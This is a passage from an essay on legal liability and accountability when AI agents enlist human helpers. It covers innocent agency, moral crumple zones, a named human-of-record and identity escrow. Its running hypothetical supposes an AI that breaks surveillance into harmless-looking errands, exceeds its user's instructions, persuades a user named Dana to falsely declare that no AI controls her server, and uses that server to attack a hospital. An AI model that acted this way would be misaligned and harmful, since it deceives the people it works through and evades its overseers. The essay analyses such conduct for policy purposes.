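The AI is less likely to succeed if some of the people who refuse also report the request. If each person has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting it, a helper comes before the first report only about one time in six, since 1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17%. Penalties help mainly by giving people a reason to refuse and report, and a law could strengthen that effect by promising not to punish helpers who come forward early. The AI would do better than one in six if it chose whom to ask, as it did after months of conversation with Dana. A report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

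### People who never knew

A penalty cannot deter somebody who doesn't know that she is doing anything wrong. The JURIST commentary describes a user who asks an AI agent to track someone's movements. The agent hires one person to note when somebody leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to see which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and its user know how the errands fit together.

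Criminal law has the doctrine of innocent agency for this. If a man kills a patient by giving a nurse a poisoned syringe and telling her it contains medicine, he is the murderer and she is innocent. Krook argues that the doctrine runs into trouble if an AI plans the crime, because the helper lacks a guilty mind and an AI cannot legally have one. In JURIST's example, the user could still be prosecuted if found. If the AI exceeded its instructions, there may be nobody to prosecute.

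Krook proposes that users and hired helpers should be liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they had no criminal intent, and that developers should be liable for systemic risks. Liability seems reasonable for a helper who carries a sealed parcel across a border for a stranger. It would be harsh on the person who photographed a building, since she could not have discovered the photograph's purpose even if she had been careful.

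### The nearest human

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a wider form of this unfairness. She argued that people who work with automated systems often become *moral crumple zones*. Although they had little control over the system, they absorb the blame to protect it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and suddenly returned control to the pilots. The public blamed the pilots more than the design that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

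A later case fits her description even better. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had apparently been watching a television programme on her phone, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours.

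The table of who owes the rent has the same tendency, since it lists Dana in every row and leaves out the company that built the AI. If the AI manipulated her or misinformed her about its plans, she would be a moral crumple zone. She is less like the safety driver if she understood the request and could have refused it. Her share of the blame should therefore depend on what she knew and could have prevented, and it should not reduce the developer's. California's law is useful here because it applies to developers as well as users.

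In his Undark essay *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, writes about the Rathbun case and warns that granting AIs personhood would permit "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they set in motion. He proposes that every agent that acts in public have a *human-of-record*, a publicly named person who authorised what it may do and remains answerable even if it exceeds that authority.

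That last condition could create the scapegoat that Elish describes. To guard against this, Schiavi would give the human real control, including the right to pause or disable the agent at any time without penalty, and require a traceable path from each action back to the person who authorised it. The scheme is fair to the extent that the human can actually exercise this control, which would be doubtful for an agent that does a thousand things an hour. It would have dealt well with Rathbun, whose operator had full control and hid. But Dana could volunteer as the human-of-record for her AI's servers and satisfy every formal condition while consulting the AI before each decision.

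### Finding somebody to sue

All of these rules assume that the victim can find the human. The hosting company knows Dana only as 83116. If she signed a false declaration under that pseudonym, the company has strong evidence against her but doesn't know who she is. It could respond in three ways, each of which reduces its customers' privacy more than the one before.

*Suspension* needs no name, since the company can simply refuse the pseudonym. *Full identification* means that every customer gives a name and address before opening an account. *Identity escrow*, which the cryptographers Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank proposed in 1998, lies between them. Dana's name travels with her account in encrypted form, and only a third party, the escrow agent, can read it:

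1. The issuer includes Dana's name in the credential that it signs.
2. When she opens an account, her phone encrypts the name with the escrow agent's public key. It also proves, without revealing the name, that the encrypted text contains the one in her credential.
3. The company stores the encrypted text next to 83116.
4. If something goes wrong, the company or a victim asks a judge to order the escrow agent to decrypt that one name.

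This requires a different credential from Dana's, because her issuer deliberately kept no record of which key was hers. It also creates a new risk, since anyone who steals or misuses the escrow agent's key could unmask every customer. Designers can reduce this risk by dividing the key. Suppose the key is the number 42, and an engineer draws the line y = 42 + 7x. A court gets the point (1, 49), a privacy regulator gets (2, 56), and a civil liberties group gets (3, 63). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find 42 where x is 0, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. (Real systems use much larger numbers and can decrypt a message without ever putting the key together.) A corrupt official would then need an accomplice in another institution, though this would be less of an obstacle to a government that controls all three.

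Full identification avoids that machinery, but its drawbacks are well documented. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of commenters. The share of malicious comments fell from 13.9% to 13% the following year, according to the country's communications regulator. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down.

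| | Suspension | Identity escrow | Full identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company knows at the start | A pseudonym | A pseudonym and a name it cannot read | A name and address |
| What a victim can do | Ask the company to close the account | Ask a court for the name, then sue | Sue, once the company or a court hands over the name |
| Main danger to honest users | An unfair ban | Secret or mass decryption | Leaks, surveillance, silence |
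| Acts that could justify it | Posting, reviewing, renting a small server | Renting enough computing power to run a capable AI, letting an agent spend large sums unattended | Opening a bank account, signing a lease, ordering synthetic DNA |

The choice should depend on whether closing the account would repair the damage, and on how many honest people need to be anonymous for that kind of act. DNA suppliers have good reason to ask for names, because a dangerous piece of DNA cannot be recalled and hardly anyone needs to order one anonymously. The case is weaker for reviews, since a fake one can be deleted and people have good reasons to post without their names. Schiavi's human-of-record goes further than anything in the table, because that person's name is public from the start. This might suit an agent that publishes accusations about people, but it would expose someone whose agent sorts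 her medical bills.

### Dana signs

Suppose the hosting company adopts escrow and a declaration for its larger servers, and Dana wants one of those servers. She reads the question about whether an AI will decide what the server is used for.

She might say yes, and the company could then refuse, limit what the server can do, ask who runs the AI, or watch the account more closely. The question may also be her first prompt to consider whether she should help the AI.

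She might falsely say no because the AI asked her to or because she fears a refusal. If the company never discovers the lie, the declaration achieves nothing. Suppose instead that someone uses the server to attack a hospital and causes €2 million of damage. The company closes the account that day. A judge orders two of the three keyholders to decrypt the name, and a week later the hospital's lawyers have Dana's address. Her conversations with the AI show that she lied, and a court orders her to pay. Her savings are €8,000, or 0.4% of the damage.

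The hospital could next try to hold the AI's developer responsible. Dana would be the hospital's best witness, but she may refuse to help if she still trusts the AI.
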